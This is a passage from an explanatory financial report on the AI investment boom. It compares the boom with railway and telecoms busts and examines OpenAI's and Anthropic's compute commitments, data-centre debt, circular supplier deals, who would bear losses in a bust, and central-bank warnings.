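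| Debt | Mainly shares, paid in instalments | Several layers of borrowing | $650 billion | Mostly paid from cash so far, but borrowing is rising |
| Use of capacity | Revenue per mile down 27 percent by 1848 | Output down by a seventh by 1932 | Most fibre dark | Heavily used |
| Speed of price decline | Moderate fare cuts | Slow | Data per strand up 20-fold in four years | About fivefold a year for a given quality of output, but chip rents are firm |
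| Rivals | More than 1,000 new lines proposed | Local monopolies | 10 national networks, up from 4 | 4 very large spenders, and 90 sellers of model access by the end of 2025 |

AI compares worst with earlier booms in how long its assets last. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* lists the type of capital as one of four things that determine how much harm a technology crash does. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble* asks whether AI will leave anything like the tracks, grids and telecoms networks of the past. If 35 percent of spending goes on buildings with a 20-year life, as Alphabet's proportions suggest, about a quarter of the original investment would have useful life left after six years, compared with about three-quarters for fibre.

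A calculation supports Wood's point that a glut of chips has less time to become useful than a glut of fibre. If customers use only 5 percent of a network and traffic doubles every year, the network fills in a little over four years. Fibre would then have about 20 years left to earn money, while a chip that lasts five years, filling at the same rate, would have less than one. The railways took about ten years to regain their earlier revenue per pound invested, longer than any AI chip is likely to be worth running.

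The best way to compare the AI and telecoms booms is by how much of their capacity is used. Much of the fibre had never carried any traffic when its owners failed, so it was not needed, at least not yet. AI data centres are clearly not in that position, because customers are queuing for AI chips.

Heavy use of AI chips today is still weak evidence of demand in 2028. The railways were also at their busiest just before the new lines opened, and earned more per mile in 1845 than they would again for 11 years. Customers in 1845 were paying to use track that companies had ordered years before. Technology companies have signed for $3 trillion of purchases and leases, most of which has yet to arrive, so current rents reflect a much smaller supply of chips than those companies have ordered.

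Prices are harder to compare, because the price of a given quality of AI output has fallen faster than any price did in the earlier booms, while chip rents have held up. In telecoms, the price of the service and the value of the equipment were closely linked. Better equipment multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground, which added directly to the glut. Better software can likewise increase the capacity of existing chips by getting more tokens out of each one.

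AI's largest investors are better placed than railway promoters and fibre companies were, partly because they have fewer rivals. The railway and fibre companies built competing routes between the same cities, and most had no other income when prices fell. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta can all slow their spending without any agreement if each sees its own returns falling, and their other businesses can cover costs while they keep old equipment running. But so far these four have behaved more like the railway companies, each spending more for fear that the others will get ahead. The neoclouds are more like the fibre companies, because they depend on one line of business and a few large customers.

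## Who would bear the losses, and could they spread?

Debt made the telecom bust worse, because network builders had to repay their loans however little the fibre earned. AI companies are now borrowing heavily too, and repaying much of that debt depends on OpenAI and Anthropic paying for computing they have ordered years ahead. If either lost its customers to cheaper models, the loss would pass to its cloud suppliers, and then to the lenders who financed the servers.

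### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

A compute commitment is a contract to buy a set amount of computing capacity over several years. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion and run until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027, equal to 88 percent of the company's annual revenue at October's pace. The total due by the end of 2030 is $451.6 billion.

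Anthropic's customers have signed contracts for less than a sixtieth of that amount, and most can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

OpenAI has made no public filing, so outsiders piece together its commitments from its suppliers' disclosures. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by a small tracking site, puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. Microsoft, the next-largest buyer, has signed for $70.9 billion. These totals are probably too high because they count contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that a buyer may never reach. Estimates also depend on what they cover. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) takes its lower figure from the October version of Anthropic's filing.

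OpenAI's plans go beyond its contracts. In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing, and by July its investor presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its cash-burn forecast to $278 billion. The two changes are consistent only if it expects much more revenue than it did in February, and cheap models would make that revenue harder to earn.

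The suppliers count the signed contracts as future sales. According to AIStockWire, Oracle has about $300 billion of AI computing contracts, all from OpenAI. Microsoft has a similar amount, including $250 billion from OpenAI, and Amazon has $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, about a fifth of the future revenue in Alphabet's signed contracts.

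### If the revenue does not arrive

A developer with plenty of cash can hide a shortfall for a while. Suppose Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $80 billion a year. Its costs other than computing were running at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding the one-off donation charge. It would be about $14 billion short in the year to September 2027. After that, its computing obligations average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, so the gap would widen to about $60 billion a year. The $119.5 billion it raised from its share sale and the accompanying private purchases would run out in a little under three years. The estimate ignores cash Anthropic already had and anything it could earn by reletting spare capacity.

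Well before the money ran out, Anthropic would try to reduce what it owes. How far it could do so depends on the supplier.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has promised | How Anthropic could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | The same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | The same, and for some capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
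| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |

The first three contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. But Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. If a supplier saw Anthropic weakening, it could stop building and limit its loss to the servers already in place.

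The SpaceX contract is much less binding than its size suggests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either company can end it with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. SpaceX might also want the capacity back, since its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes using its computing for its own AI, including training Grok 5. Across all of Anthropic's suppliers, AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of commitments as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for OpenAI, the larger buyer.

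AI developers are more likely to renegotiate their big cloud contracts than to escape them entirely. A cloud company that insists on full payment may push a developer into bankruptcy, where an American court can let the developer abandon the contract. The cloud company would then join the other unsecured creditors and have to find a new customer for the capacity. It could easily do better by accepting lower payments over a longer period, especially if it also owns shares in the developer.

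A supplier's loss in a default depends on why the developer failed. Suppose a developer stops paying a supplier $10 billion a year for a group of data centres. If the developer's customers have moved to open-weight models, the companies hosting those models will need servers, and one of them might rent the same machines for $7 billion a year. The supplier would then lose $3 billion a year. If customers have instead cut back on AI, the supplier might find no tenant at a price that covers its loans.

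### Where the money comes from in 2026

Until this year the largest companies paid for most of their data centres with their own cash. Now that their free cash flow is nearly gone, they have turned to lenders. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of AI-related borrowing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of its November assessment. Such borrowing rose from less than 6 percent of bonds issued by financially strong non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026. The Bank of England counted less, about $450 billion by the start of October, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. The two central banks probably define AI-related debt differently.

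The hyperscalers' own bonds make up a large part of the total. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. Pension funds, insurers and bond funds are the usual buyers of such bonds.

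The largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in the boom, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The exposure of private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, is the hardest to measure because they publish little about their loans.

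Suppliers also provide some of the finance. In late November Oracle said it had secured all the money for its current round of building, including funds from its suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Oracle is therefore unlikely to run out of money before the data centres are finished, but its lenders and suppliers would be exposed to losses if OpenAI could not pay for them afterwards.

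### Debt that stays off the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can also let another company own the data centre and borrow against the hyperscaler's promise to pay rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler records the lease as a liability only when the building comes into use, so until then a promise lasting decades may appear only in the notes to its accounts.

Meta financed its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana this way. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, owns 80 percent of the joint venture, and all $27 billion of the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bonds had a strong A+ credit rating but paid 6.58 percent interest.

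Anthropic has a similar arrangement for Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion, bought the chips and now leases them to Anthropic. Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms, arranged the debt, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, according to the companies' filings cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

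The guarantee determines who would lose if Anthropic stopped paying. Suppose Anthropic still owed the full $35 billion and the chips sold for $15 billion. If the sale money went first to the lenders with a guarantee, Broadcom would have to pay the $14 billion they were still owed, and the other lenders would lose their $6 billion. According to the Fed, chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of processors that AI companies buy with borrowed money. A drop in the price of used chips could therefore cost a chipmaker money through both lower sales and payments on its guarantees.

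Three central banks have added up the commitments, each for a different group of companies.

| | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | More than $3 trillion | Future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven technology companies |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | More than $4 trillion | Off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic |
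| Bank of England | More than $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' commitments and their recorded debts together |

These estimates largely count the same promises, so adding them together would double-count. They also include payments for things the companies need anyway, such as electricity. But the seven companies the Fed examined had only a little over $800 billion of recorded debt in mid-2026, so their balance sheets leave out most of what they have agreed to pay. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the commitments have also grown faster than the debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said that complicated financing makes it harder for investors to see who would bear the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

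Lichtenberg compares these arrangements with Citigroup's in 2007, when the bank had to bring $49 billion of assets back onto its books from separate vehicles it had set up to hold them. The comparison is fair on secrecy but weaker on how quickly the debt could return. Citigroup's vehicles relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew within weeks, while data-centre vehicles mostly borrow for years. The ECB expects that if earnings disappointed, the debt would gradually appear on the technology companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings would worsen.

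### When a supplier invests in its own customer

In a circular deal, a supplier funds a customer, who spends some of the money on the supplier's products. Amazon's deals with Anthropic are an example. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026 it promised up to $25 billion more, with $5 billion immediately and the rest if Anthropic met certain targets, according to inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud division over ten years.

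Anthropic's promised $100 billion of spending averages about $10 billion a year, so Amazon's first $5 billion would return to it as roughly six months of cloud sales. Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion it has offered, that would cover at most a third of the spending, and the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. Amazon's sales to Anthropic are therefore mostly real business if Anthropic keeps earning money, but part of the growth Amazon reports depends on its own investment. The ECB wrote that such deals "inflate the expected revenues" of the companies involved.

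OpenAI depended on its suppliers even more heavily in one round of fundraising. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in funding, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. On the same day, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing from Nvidia.

Stakes in AI developers also affect reported profits. If Amazon paid $8 billion for shares that rose to $40 billion, it would report a $32 billion gain without selling any. If the shares then lost half their value, it would report a $20 billion loss. Alphabet and Amazon both include gains on Anthropic in "other income", according to an ECB footnote that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so their price changes every day. Alphabet's $8.7 billion loss on shareholdings in the third quarter shows how quickly such gains can reverse.

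An investor that also supplies a developer would lose in several ways at once if the developer failed. Amazon, for example, would lose cloud sales, report a loss on its shares in the developer, and have idle servers. Before the failure, the developer's rising share price and growing orders would have made Amazon look healthier. ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge."

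### Who loses first?

The order below is based on legal claims and the strength of each group's other income, in a scenario where a leading developer's revenue falls well short of its commitments.

1. Shareholders of the developer lose first, because they are entitled only to what is left after everyone else. If Anthropic lost half the $1.5 trillion value at which it sold shares, its owners would lose $750 billion, even if it went on paying every supplier. Amazon and Alphabet are among those owners.
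2. Neoclouds have borrowed to buy chips and often depend on a few tenants. A neocloud's own shareholders could lose everything if one large tenant left, and its lenders would take over the equipment.
3. Hyperscalers would have unused capacity but could absorb the loss out of other profits. Oracle belongs between them and the neoclouds. It has a large software business, but its AI contracts all come from OpenAI.
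4. Lenders lose after shareholders. Those who lent to a single data centre or a set of chips have the least protection, unless a stronger company has guaranteed the debt. Owners of Microsoft's or Alphabet's bonds have much less to fear.
5. Pension funds and insurers own many of these bonds and much of the private credit. A fund that can wait for repayment need not care if a bond's price drops, but it does lose money if the borrower defaults. Life insurers already have unusually high debts relative to their own capital, and some private credit funds have been limiting withdrawals, according to the Fed.
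6. Households have no direct claim on a data centre, but they own technology shares through funds and pensions.

Households would, however, be among the first to lose money, because share prices drop within days of bad news, while a default may take years. Someone with an index fund could lose a large part of their savings before any data-centre borrower missed a payment.

### What central banks expect

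The most direct warning came from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that trouble in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others. In particular, it said that investors who had borrowed to buy AI shares might have to cover their losses by selling other assets, including government bonds, which would push up borrowing costs for countries that had nothing to do with AI.

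That route had a mild test in November, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week and some hedge funds made the falls worse by cutting their borrowing. Other markets were barely affected, and AI shares then recovered part of the loss. But no important borrower had failed, so the week tested only the effect of falling share prices.

In the Fed's autumn survey of market participants, 87 percent mentioned AI among the main risks over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50 percent in May, according to 澎湃新闻's *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (2026). Respondents worried about cyberattacks as well as share prices and financing, so the figure does not measure how many expected a crash.

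The ECB came closest to Wood's argument. It warned that competition from cheaper AI models, or worries about financing, could undermine the earnings investors expect, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The ECB presented this as a risk, whereas Wood presents it as likely. It also judged that euro area banks had little direct exposure to AI shares and bonds, but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other lenders that are more exposed.

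The best-known estimate of the damage is from Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-highest official at the International Monetary Fund. In October 2025, she calculated that a stock market fall as large as the dotcom crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She thought it could cut American economic growth by about two percentage points through lower consumer spending alone. Her scenario covers the whole stock market, so it would overstate the effect of a fall limited to AI companies.

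Economists often assume that people eventually spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. If American households had owned all the shares that lost $4 trillion in November, and prices had not recovered, their spending would have dropped by about $120 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of the American economy. That would slow growth but would not by itself cause a recession.

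Cuts in construction would add to the effect. The four largest spenders' investment equals a little over 2 percent of American output, so halving it would remove spending equal to about 1 percent of output. The effect on the United States would be smaller because many of the chips are imported, so countries such as Taiwan and South Korea would bear part of the loss.

### The case for containment

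The main reason to expect limited damage is that the largest borrowers have other profits. Alphabet's operations produced $42.3 billion of cash in the third quarter. If it cut capital expenditure back to its 2025 rate of about $23 billion a quarter, it would have $19 billion a quarter left over. Paying all $98.5 billion of its guarantees for other companies' projects would take about seven months of operating cash.

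Alphabet could not cut that far at once, because it has signed so many purchase contracts. If it did cut, its suppliers would lose the orders, so limiting Alphabet's losses could mean large losses at Nvidia and at the companies building data centres.

Banks are also stronger than they were before 2008. The Fed reports that American banks' capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected, is close to record levels. The $1 trillion of AI exposure includes loans to some of the most profitable companies in the world, so only a fraction of it is likely to go bad. The ECB also thinks euro-area banks are well placed to absorb shocks.

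Central banks and governments would be less able to soften a bust than they were in the past. Central banks cut interest rates sharply after the dotcom crash and again in 2008. In late 2026, with a war in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, major central banks have been raising rates, and investors expect more increases. Government bond yields are close to their highest in almost two decades in several rich countries, and governments with heavy debts have less room to borrow their way out of a recession. A severe fall in AI shares would reduce inflation, which might allow central banks to reverse course.
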